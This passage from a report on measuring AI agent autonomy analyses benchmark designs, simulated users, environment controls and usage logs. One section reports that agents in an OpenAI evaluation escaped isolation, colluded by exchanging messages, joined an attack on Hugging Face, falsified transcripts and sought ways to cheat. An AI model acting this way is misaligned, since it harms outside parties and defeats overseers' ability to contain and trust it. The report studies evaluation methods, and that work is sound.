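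The benchmark has 397 tasks: 115 in coding, 100 in telecom support, 94 in retail, 31 in airline bookings, 30 in research planning and 27 in bargaining. Wu and colleagues adapted them from two existing benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 plays the users and judges the results that software cannot check. Four human reviewers examined a sample of 79 scenarios for realism and consistency and passed 91% of them, but they did not check how the simulated users behave.

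Five models attempted each task once per setting. The figures below are averages across the six fields, and the last column gives the share of tasks that failed at A1 but succeeded at A3.

| Agent's model | Success at A1 | Success at A3 | Change (points) | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.7% | 35.6% | +16.9 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.1% | 23.8% | +13.7 | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 20.8% | +8.9 | 16.2% |
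| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 20.5% | +2.5 | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 0.4% | −0.2 | 0.5% |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current agents. How the models used help is more interesting. Llama, by far the weakest, gained nothing from a partner. In coding, the user took 41% of the steps in its A3 runs, yet Llama completed under 2% of the tasks. In research planning, Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal in 87% of the tasks and none passed, but it drew on its user less than any other model did in any field.

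Access to help can also worsen performance. GPT-4.1 completed 5 of the 31 airline tasks alone and 3 with a partner. The rescue rate implies that 2 of those 3 were new successes, so with a partner it must have failed 4 of the 5 tasks it had completed alone. Some of this may be chance, since each task had one run per setting. Chance probably inflates the rescue rates too, because agents would have completed some of the failed tasks on a second unaided attempt. Running A1 twice would show how many.

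In some fields, the gap between A1 and A3 reflects missing information more than lack of skill. For example, a customer-service agent cannot know which cabin the customer wants if it cannot ask. Wu and colleagues therefore compare all three tested settings only in coding and research planning, where the full task is available at the start. GPT-4.1's success rate in coding rose from 39.1% at A1 to 52.2% at A3 and 63.5% at A4. In research planning, it rose from 13.3% to 66.7% and then 70.0%.

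These figures can substitute for an assisted evaluation, with A3 roughly equivalent to consultation. At a threshold of 0.6, GPT-4.1 would pass at A3 in research planning but only at A4 in coding. At 0.8, it would fail at every tested setting in both fields.

At A4, the simulated user also sent one prepared message at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked for help. Of the tasks that had failed at A3, 27 succeeded at A4, while 13 that had succeeded at A3 failed. An AI judge attributed 7 of the 13 new failures to messages that came too early and 6 to redundant or distracting ones. In research planning, there were 8 new successes and 7 new failures. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prepared message, because A4 also instructs the agent to give the user's messages high priority and sets a lower bar for seeking approval.

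Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 one kind of help at a time. Of the failed tasks with a hidden requirement, it then completed 29% with clarification alone, 17% with feedback alone and 21% with all three kinds together. When the agent had to reconcile several people's wishes, feedback alone worked best, at 35%. In five of the six types of problem, one kind of help worked better than all three combined, though some of the differences were small. These results cast doubt on an assumption of assisted evaluation, which adds kinds of help in a fixed order and expects their benefits to accumulate. For example, an agent that lacks a fact may gain nothing from the approvals in the second round.

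On tasks with risky actions, control alone prevented every unauthorised action, while clarification or feedback alone prevented about half. Having a partner also made all five models safer on these tasks, by an average of 26.9 percentage points. But that comparison favours A3 by design, because at A1 nobody can give permission. Every protected action therefore counts as unauthorised, and an agent can stay safe only by not taking it.

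The user's manner also affected the results. With the same tasks and authority, GPT-4.1's success rate in coding varied by 22 points across users such as an impatient "speed hacker" and a detailed senior reviewer. In bargaining it varied by 63 points, though a tougher negotiator makes the task itself harder. The share of steps the user contributed hardly changed, so two helpers can give the same amount of help and produce different grades.

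### When the user holds some of the controls

In HAS-Bench, removing the user usually makes a task harder. In a telephone support test from *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the user makes tasks easier, because the user holds controls that the agent needs. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, such as one that switches on roaming for a customer's line. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, such as one that turns airplane mode on or off. To restore a data connection, the agent may have to change an account setting and then talk the customer through several changes on the phone. Software checks whether the connection works at the end.

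The researchers ran 114 of these tasks in three modes. In the default mode, the agent and the customer each use their own tools. In the no-user mode, the agent receives a written summary of the problem and controls all the tools. In the "oracle plan" mode, the customer takes part again, but the agent receives the full list of correct actions for both sides. *Benchmarking Agents in Collaborative Real World Scenarios*, a post by Sierra, the company behind the test, calls the first two modes "interactive" and "solo".

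GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of default runs, 18 points lower than without the user, and OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 42%, 25 points lower. Since the fault and the actions that fix it are the same in both modes, the gap comes mainly from having to work through someone else. The agent has to find out what is on the customer's screen, give instructions that the customer can follow and notice when a step has gone wrong. An agent given the oracle plan already has the correct actions and doesn't need to diagnose the fault, so its remaining failures come mostly from guiding the customer. Both models did better with the plan than in the default mode, and o4-mini gained more.

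The gap has causes besides communication. In the no-user mode, the summary also states what counts as success, which a customer might explain badly. The simulated customer makes mistakes too. Reviewers found errors in 8 of 50 telecom conversations, and in 3 of those the errors were serious enough to prevent success. At that rate, serious errors could account for about 6 points of the drop, so most of it must have other causes.

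The gap narrowed from 30–40 points to under 20 on longer tasks. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that communication is not the only bottleneck. That is reasonable, but success in the default mode was close to zero for tasks with more than seven actions, so it could hardly fall further.

The absolute scores are now out of date. In 2026, Sierra reported that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the telecom tasks and on the older retail and airline tasks. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 with seven different simulated customers and recorded success rates of 83% to 96.5% on the telecom tasks. With a success rate of 96.5%, the model could gain at most 3.5 points from working without the customer.

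The no-user mode tests whether an agent can fix the phone when given the controls. This differs from what the first round of an assisted evaluation tests, though the two look similar. In a real support call the customer keeps the phone, so the agent's success in the default mode is a better guide to how it would do there. Removing the user can take away a source of information, as in HAS-Bench, or give the agent control of the user's tools, and these changes move the score in opposite directions.

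### Simulated users

With users simulated by a language model, an evaluator can run hundreds of tasks at several levels of help in a day and give the simulated user the same instructions each time. But the grade may then reflect how the agent works with a language model rather than with people.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing customers in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench. The agent, which always ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the simulated users gave it a higher success rate than people did. They were also more cooperative and polite, and put more details into each message, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode" for agents. Only 1% of the messages from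 a GPT-4o user were short, compared with 29% of people's.

A gap of that size could change the grade in the earlier example. If the 0.84 with consultation came from a simulated user and the score fell by 14 points with real people, the agent would score 0.70 and miss L3. An over-helpful simulated user can raise an L2 agent's grade to L3 or L4, but it cannot affect whether the agent gets L5, because the agent works alone in the first round.

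Simulated users can also understate how well an agent does with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39% of the time. Part of this is a selection effect, since tasks chosen because the agent failed five times would probably produce some successes in further runs with the same simulated user. Selection is a less likely explanation for the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated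 users predicted the second group's results less accurately. An agent could therefore reach the threshold with one group of users and miss it with another.

The choice of simulated user also affects scores when no people are involved. In a check by Wu and colleagues on 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 15% alone and in 27% to 40% with a partner, depending on which of four models played the partner. Every partner helped, but the most useful one raised the success rate more than twice as much as the least useful. Jain and Sandhu found that GPT-5.5's score varied by up to 15 points with the choice of simulated user, across 375 tasks in four fields.

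They also found that simulated users often broke their instructions by giving information before the agent asked for it. One opened a support call with its name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to request. This had little effect on success rates, but in successful runs, agents with these users made about one fewer tool call on average and asked fewer questions. A test that measures how often an agent asks for help would then understate it, and the error would not show up in the agent's success rate.

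Making simulated users more difficult does not necessarily make them realistic. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) built simulated users with four kinds of uncooperative behaviour, and strong agents did markedly worse with them. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulated user to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to those people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

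Users may judge a task's success differently from a test's automatic scoring. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the automatic scoring had marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passed. The participants were paid to play a role and had no real booking at stake, so actual customers might judge differently from them.

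Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. In an assisted evaluation, people would be most useful in the rounds where the success rate is close to $T$, because a difference of a few points there decides the level.

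## Tests that vary the environment

A grade for how much help an agent needs applies only to the environment in which someone tested it. An evaluator can measure the environment's effect by keeping the user's role the same in every run and changing the surroundings instead. To isolate one form of interaction, the evaluator changes a single property of the environment and keeps the task, model, scaffold and budget fixed. If $S_1$ is the success rate with the property and $S_0$ the rate without it, the effect of the property is

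$$\Delta = S_1 - S_0.$$

For the agent that looks for flights to Lisbon, the comparisons could look like this.

| Form of interaction | Version without it | Version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | The agent submits all its searches at once | It sees each result before the next search |
| Lasting state | The booking system resets after a failed attempt | Every booking remains |
| Independent change | The airport is already closed at the start | The airport closes during the run |
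| Other agents | Seats sell out on a recorded schedule | Another agent buys seats and reacts to what the first one does |

The two versions in each row need the same goal and the same final check. The scaffold also has to stay the same, because its effect can be larger than the environment's. In *Δτ-Bench*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 42.3% of tasks with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and in 31.7% with the standard one. The step limit is harder to keep neutral, because an agent that has to react to a change usually needs more steps, and a tight limit can make it fail a task it would otherwise have finished. The limit should be the same in both versions and high enough that it rarely ends a run.

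### Feedback

In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested the role of feedback in ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. Their strongest agent, a small Qwen model trained on the games, solved 91.8% of 134 games it had not seen. When they blanked out every observation, it still solved 74.6%.

That drop of 17 points understates how much the agent relied on feedback, because it had two sources of feedback and could manage with either. Besides observations, ALFWorld gives agents a list of the actions currently possible, which includes taking a bowl from a cabinet only if the bowl is there. When Chen and Chen added false "take" options to the list but left the observations intact, the agent solved 83.6% of tasks. When they altered both the list and the observations, it solved 23.9%.

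The games can also be solved with very little feedback. Chen and Chen wrote a script that visits cupboards and shelves in a fixed order, based on where objects usually were in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the target is present. Once it has the target, it carries out a fixed sequence of actions. The script solved all 134 games. A high score in ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence that an agent adapts to what it observes.

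To make feedback matter more, Chen and Chen gave each manipulation of an object a 30% chance of failing, in which case the game state did not change. The script's success rate fell to 33.6%, and adding a rule to repeat any action that had no effect restored it to 100%. The trained agent repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games, because it detected the failure later, when its next action turned out to be impossible. Some of the drops in these tests may reflect unfamiliar input rather than a lack of perception, since the agent's training had not included empty observations or false options.

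Another way to remove feedback is to ask for the whole plan in advance. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) includes one prompt for a robot planner that writes the full sequence of actions at the start and another for one that works in a closed loop. Asking for the whole plan removes feedback more completely than blank observations do, but differences in the prompts' wording could also affect the results.

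### Lasting state

An agent that makes lasting changes has to know which changes took effect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, tested this with 15 open-weight models on 24 invented tasks, such as booking a train, refunding a customer and repairing a program. Every model had the same scaffold, tools and limits. In 12 of the tasks, the agent must change the state of a simulated system. The researchers ran a version of these 12 in which the first reply to the crucial operation was ambiguous, such as "pending". The operation had taken effect in half of the runs.

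Both kinds of run look the same to the agent up to that reply. In the earlier notation, the history $h_t$ is the same while the state $s_t$ differs. An agent that doesn't check may end up with two tickets if it retries, or none if it finishes. Looking up the existing bookings works in both cases.

| Reply to the crucial operation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Clear | 70 of 180 (39%) |
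| Ambiguous, and the operation had taken effect | 67 of 180 (37%) |
| Ambiguous, and it had not | 14 of 180 (8%) |

The ambiguous reply occurred in only 310 runs because some agents never attempted the operation. In 235 of these, the agent did not successfully check the state or retry. Agents in this group reached the goal in 52 of the 119 runs where the operation had taken effect and in none of the 116 where it had not. Most of the 235 runs ended with the agent submitting its work as finished. This pattern would result if agents assumed that "pending" meant success, but the records do not show what they assumed. Zhu and colleagues chose this breakdown after seeing the results, so it needs to be repeated, but a gap between 37% and 8% is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the two best models, which each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with clear replies, succeeded in only about half of their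 runs with ambiguous ones.

This is a controlled test of whether agents keep track of lasting state. It does not measure how much harder lasting state makes a task, because that would require a version of the task in which the effects of mistakes do not last.

*AGIBenchmark* also tests how agents handle corrections. Each run starts with one outdated piece of information, such as an old expense limit. When the agent first uses this information, an explicit notice corrects it. The final goal stays the same as in the ordinary version. Of 129 successes in the ordinary version, 52 became failures with the correction, while 20 of 231 failures became successes. Each model attempted each version once, so chance accounts for some changes in both directions. Overall, there were 32 fewer successes across 360 pairs of runs, a drop of about 9 percentage points.

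The corrections in *AGIBenchmark* arrive only in response to the agent's own tool calls, so they are not independent events, and nothing happens in real time. Most come before the agent has acted on the old information, so they mainly test whether it adopts an announced change. In the software tasks, where the correction came after the agent had begun editing, seven results improved and one got worse.

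The study also shows how hard it is to keep everything else fixed. Eleven runs took place twice by accident, with the same random seed. The three pairs that ran on the same rented machine were identical word for word, but all eight pairs that ran with different versions of a graphics driver diverged, and five of them differed in their score or in whether the correction arrived. Even a fixed scaffold, which makes two environments comparable for one model, may not make two models comparable. One model often wrote its tool calls in a format that the server software did not recognise, which ended 60 of its 72 runs, and the model completed nothing.

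### Change while the agent works

*Gaia2* comes closest to isolating independent change. Its agents use a simulated phone with 12 apps, and its clock normally keeps running while the model generates text. Timing matters in 160 of its tasks. For example, an agent might have to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab and, if nobody answers within three minutes, order one itself. An action counts if it comes no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

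The developers at Meta reran these tasks with the same tools and scheduled events, but without counting the time the model took to respond.

| Model | Response time counts | Response time does not count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.1% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 evidently could do about a third of the tasks but was too slow to do any of them on time. Its score rose slightly when it reasoned less, to 2.3% at low effort and 5.2% at minimal effort. On *Gaia2*'s untimed tasks that require long sequences of actions, more reasoning raised the score, from 31.9% at minimal effort to 52.7% at low and 69.2% at high. Extra reasoning can therefore make an agent fail timed tasks even though it helps on untimed ones. Letting agents call several tools at once changed the timed scores by less than two points, so the scaffold was not the main obstacle. These models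 date from 2025, and the test's design is now more useful than their scores.

The comparison isolates the effect of delay, which is only part of the difficulty of a changing environment. In both versions, events occur and the agent has to notice them and change its plan. To measure the difficulty of noticing and adapting to events, an evaluator would need a version where the same information is available from the start, as in *AGIBenchmark*'s ordinary condition. The difference between GPT-5's 69.2% and 0.0% can't be used instead, because the timed and untimed tasks are different tasks.

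Another part of *Gaia2* repeats existing tasks with added disturbances, which are failing tools and irrelevant events such as junk email. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 31.2% of runs without disturbances, 35.0% at a low level, 23.8% at medium and 8.1% at high. Because both kinds of disturbance become more frequent together, an evaluator can conclude that the combination is harmful but can't tell which kind caused the agent to fail.

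An environment's rules can change as well as its state. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) has an agent make a series of decisions in finance, health care, cybersecurity or manufacturing. In the static version, the same factors determine the best choice throughout. In the other version, one factor stops mattering and another replaces it, while the effect of a third reverses, all without warning. The two versions are well matched for testing whether an agent notices that what it has learned no longer applies. But the second version changes two rules at once, so an evaluator cannot tell from the result which change caused more trouble.

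### Other agents

To test work with other agents, *Gaia2* replaces apps with agents. For example, the main agent has to ask a contacts agent for information instead of searching the contacts itself. The tasks and the final check stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 27.9% of runs with agents in place of apps, compared with 31.2% when it used the apps directly. That difference is too small to interpret, since *Gaia2* reports both 27.7% and 23.8% for the same model on the same tasks at the same medium level of disturbance.

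The choice of partner made a larger difference. Teams succeeded in 8.5% of runs with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick as both the main agent and the app agents, and in 29.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 in both roles. Mixed teams succeeded in 16% to 19%. Any grade for work with other agents therefore has to be reported with the names of those agents.

This test changes more than the number of agents, because the main agent also loses direct access to its tools. The app agents act only when the main agent calls on them and never compete with it. τ²-Bench's comparison of runs with and without a customer has a similar problem, because removing the customer gives the agent the customer's controls.

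The last row of the flight table would give a cleaner test. An evaluator records what a rival agent did in one run and replays it in the next, so the same seats disappear at the same moments but the rival no longer reacts. If the tested agent does equally well in both versions, the rival's reactions make the task no harder than a fixed schedule of seat losses would.

### Benchmarks that change several things at once

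*Δτ-Bench* varies an agent's tools across six versions. Its 1,588 tasks cover 42 fields. From one version to the next, some tools get new names or formats, some split into several tools, and others merge. Automated checks confirm that the tools can still do everything they could before. The user's request and the required final state also stay the same, which makes the comparison between versions more controlled.

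However, the shortest correct sequence of calls can change in length between versions, and some tool descriptions become incomplete or out of date. A lower success rate could therefore be due to the new interface, a longer sequence or poorer documentation. The developers separated some of these causes by controlling which tools the agent could see. The success rate rose as they removed irrelevant and outdated tools, but it did not rise further when they also gave the agent the correct sequence of calls. The remaining failures therefore came mostly from the agent using the right tools incorrectly.

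The tools never change during a run, so an agent that starts each run afresh only has to deal with unfamiliar tools. Changes matter only to an agent that carries over what it learned from an earlier version. *Δτ-Bench* tests this case with a controlled comparison. Agents started with the same written notes on how to do the tasks, which the developers either left alone or updated as the tools changed. Updating the notes made surprisingly little difference. With GPT-5.5, success averaged 39.6% with the old notes and 40.8% with updated ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 33.9% and 36.8%.

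The scoring can miss unwanted lasting changes to the database. A run passes if it makes all the required changes, even if it makes others too. An agent that books the right flight and also cancels the user's hotel could therefore pass.

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agents into one online survival game for seven hours. Their characters had to eat and rest, and could gather materials, make equipment, build houses and fight monsters. The effects of their actions persisted in the game world. All the agents used Claude Code as their scaffold, with the same instructions and tools. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 48.7 out of 100, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the lowest, 18.5. The number of actions an agent took was a poor predictor of its score. Gemini 4 Argon scored 44.9 with 1,935 actions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 25.2 with 13,117.

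The design works for comparing models in a demanding environment, but not for explaining their failures, because every agent always faced lasting consequences, a clock that kept running and other players together. For example, five agents built all 37 parts of a shelter, but two of them never fitted the lock, although the game's guide described it on the same page. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents lose such details over a long run. An evaluator could test this by starting the same agents next to a finished shelter. If they still forgot the lock, the length of the run would not be the cause.

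The test was also run only once, with all the agents in the same world, so one agent's result could depend on what another had done. An agent that spent its time on a house also had less time for fighting. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs are needed to show how stable the scores are.

### A two-by-two test

Changing one factor at a time can mislead if the factors affect each other. An evaluator can check for this by taking two factors with two settings each and testing all four combinations. For example, an agent could work alone or with a user who answers its questions, in an environment that is static or keeps changing.

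| | Static | Changing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With help | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

If the two factors were independent, the changing environment would cost 0.20 with help as well, and the agent would succeed in 0.65 of tasks instead of 0.82. Help reduces the loss from 0.20 to 0.03. The difference between the two losses is called the interaction:

$$(0.80 - 0.60) - (0.85 - 0.82) = 0.17.$$

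In the table, the effects of help and of a changing environment depend on each other. Help adds 0.05 in the static environment and 0.22 in the changing one. With a success threshold of 0.8, the agent passes alone in the static environment, which makes it L5 in an assisted evaluation. It needs help to pass in the changing environment, so it gets a lower level there. An evaluator who tested the agent alone in a static environment and then with help in a changing one would see 0.80 and 0.82, and might conclude that neither factor mattered.

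The interaction appears in both success rates and odds. Success rates near 1 have little room to move, which could create an apparent interaction, but odds are less affected by this. When the agent works alone, the changing environment cuts its odds of success from 4 to 1.5, a factor of about 2.7. When it has help, the odds fall from 5.7 to 4.6, a factor of about 1.2.

Measuring an interaction also takes many runs, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four success rates. With 100 independent tasks in each cell, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction would run from about 0.01 to 0.33, and with 400 it would run from about 0.09 to 0.25. Using the same tasks in all four cells would usually narrow the interval further.

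The evaluator also has to decide whether the clock keeps running while the user answers. If it stops, the user's help will look more useful than it would be in practice. The 0.82 may also come from a user who did part of the agent's observing by noticing the changes and pointing them out.

Chen and Chen's results show an interaction of this kind. Emptying the observations lowered their agent's score by 17 points when the list of possible actions was accurate, and by 60 points when it contained false options. Testing either source alone would have made feedback seem far less important than it was.

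### When the stated level is wrong

A description of a test environment may overstate what the agent has to handle. A nearly fixed routine can solve ALFWorld, although it appears to require repeated observation. In *Gaia2*'s Adaptability tasks, the agent must adapt only to events that result from its own actions, such as a friend's reply to its email. The agents in *ASIWorld* share a world, but they completed only one trade with each other and never entered a dungeon together, so the scores mostly describe individual play.

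The source of the tasks can be equally misleading. Li and colleagues point out that Mind2Web, a test built from real websites, uses saved pages and compares each action the agent predicts with what a person did, so the agent gets no feedback from the website. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark with changes of time and place, sorts other tests of tool use by what happens in them. In several tests with elaborate simulated apps, nothing changes unless the agent acts.

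The opposite mistake, treating an environment as more closed than it is, is more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that it intended to isolate from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment, but its actual environment included hundreds of other agents and another company's computers.

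Apart from the harm, this undermines the evaluation as a measurement. METR found that the agents together achieved things that none could have achieved alone, so a result from one run no longer describes one agent. The runs also stop being independent. If the results of $n$ runs have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they contain as much information about the success rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

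independent runs. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 92. The margin of error around a success rate of 50% would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 10.

METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed, which is a serious problem for any grade based on trajectories. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so the evaluators were wrong about the tasks as well as the environment.

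METR's figures are approximate. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data was missing some of the activity. But no plausible error in the counts would mean that the agents they studied were isolated.

Evaluators therefore need to test the boundary of an environment as well as the agent inside it. They should monitor what agents reach, using records that the agents cannot edit, and report the environment that the agents actually had. A run in which nothing gets out is only weak evidence that the boundary would hold against a more capable agent.

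## Measuring autonomy in real use

A test shows how an agent performs under conditions that an evaluator chose. Researchers use logs to find out how much autonomy people give agents in their own work. A log usually contains the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, the time of each, and any approvals or interruptions. A company can use it to calculate how long an agent ran before it stopped, how often it asked a question, and how many of its actions had to wait for approval.

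Logs are weaker evidence of supervision. Suppose two developers each give a coding agent a task that takes it 40 minutes. One reads every line as it appears and the other goes to lunch. If neither interrupts, their logs look the same. Logs also don't show whether the agent needed the help it got, because nobody repeated the task without that help. Most logs end with the session, so they don't record faults that appear later.

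### How long Claude Code runs

In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual tool calls from agents that other companies build on its models.

Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, which hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth was limited to a very small share of turns.

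After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which could explain the decline even if nobody changed their habits. For example, if one in 500 of the existing users' turns lasts more than 45 minutes and none of the newcomers' do, the overall share falls to one in 1,000 once newcomers account for half of all turns.

Run time also depends on how fast the model generates text. Anthropic offers a fast mode that is 2.5 times as quick, which would cut a 40-minute turn to 16 minutes if the turn consisted entirely of generating text, although the agent would do the same work with the same lack of supervision. A long turn can also be a sign of trouble. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

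### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

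Anthropic suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and rarely have to step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. This explanation fits both trends, and it would mean that counting approvals alone exaggerates how much control experienced users give up. But Anthropic acknowledges that the rise in interruptions could also come from harder tasks.

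The comparison may also partly reflect differences between users. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These were the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as Claude classified them.

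| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
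| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Anthropic takes the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that the agent may be asking needless questions or stopping at the wrong moments. Logs can't resolve this because they record the help an agent requested rather than the help it needed. The largest group of interruptions is a reason for caution, because in those cases the user had information that the agent lacked and had not obtained by asking.

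### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they use in practice. It notes that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models cannot fully explain the growth. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

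Neither finding establishes an overhang. If people take weeks to learn what a new model can do, a sudden improvement would also produce a smooth curve. The internal figures are consistent with users adjusting as fast as the model improved, whereas an overhang requires users to lag behind. The number of interventions per session also depends on session length.

Anthropic's comparison with METR's time horizon is even harder to interpret, because METR counts human working time rather than the agent's running time. If the agent works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn equals seven hours of human work, which is more than Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours. At the same speed, the median turn of 45 seconds equals seven and a half minutes of human work. That is far below the horizon, but a turn can be short simply because the user asked for a small fix.

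The conditions differ as well. METR's agents work without a user, and their mistakes have no real consequences. The horizon's 50% success rate is also too low for many kinds of work.

The approval settings are better evidence of the overhang. If experienced users can approve everything automatically without getting worse results, some newer users could probably do the same. The study does not compare results, though, and experienced users may be better at choosing which tasks to leave to the agent. A company could test this by randomly assigning similar tasks to sessions with and without required approval and comparing the finished work. Until someone does, the overhang is plausible for routine approvals and much less certain for long, consequential tasks.

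### A million separate tool calls

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents built by other companies and had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A call with a risk of 1 would have no consequences if it went wrong, while one with a risk of 10 could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

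| Group of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most calls had low risk, while autonomy varied more widely. Few groups scored high on both. One that did, planting hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many such calls came from security tests. It also could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. If they were, a risk score of 2.2 seems low, since trades can lose money and are hard to reverse. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are more useful for comparing groups than as absolute measurements.

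About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A human appeared to be in the loop in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex work. Checking each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

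Claude classified the data, which privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading. In their checks on other data, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper bound. The true figure could still be higher, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

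Measuring single calls also misses what happens over a whole session. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and each call is independent, an agent that makes 50 calls has a $1 - 0.992^{50} \approx 33\%$ chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain products, so fewer sessions would contain one, but 0.8% is still a poor guide to the risk of a session. Calls that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then posts a summary on a public page.

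The sampling gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding session with 200 edits counts as much as 200 agents that each send one reminder. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of agents in use could be much smaller. Anthropic also left out groups with too few calls or customers, which protects privacy but may remove some of the most unusual uses.

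### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. The researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude, rather than measuring how long the agent worked. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

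These two shares describe the division of work better than run time does, and a single overall percentage would hide them. In a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions, a typical user would make 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30% overall. With 20 of each, the user would make 14 and 4, or 45% overall, although the user's share of each type was the same.

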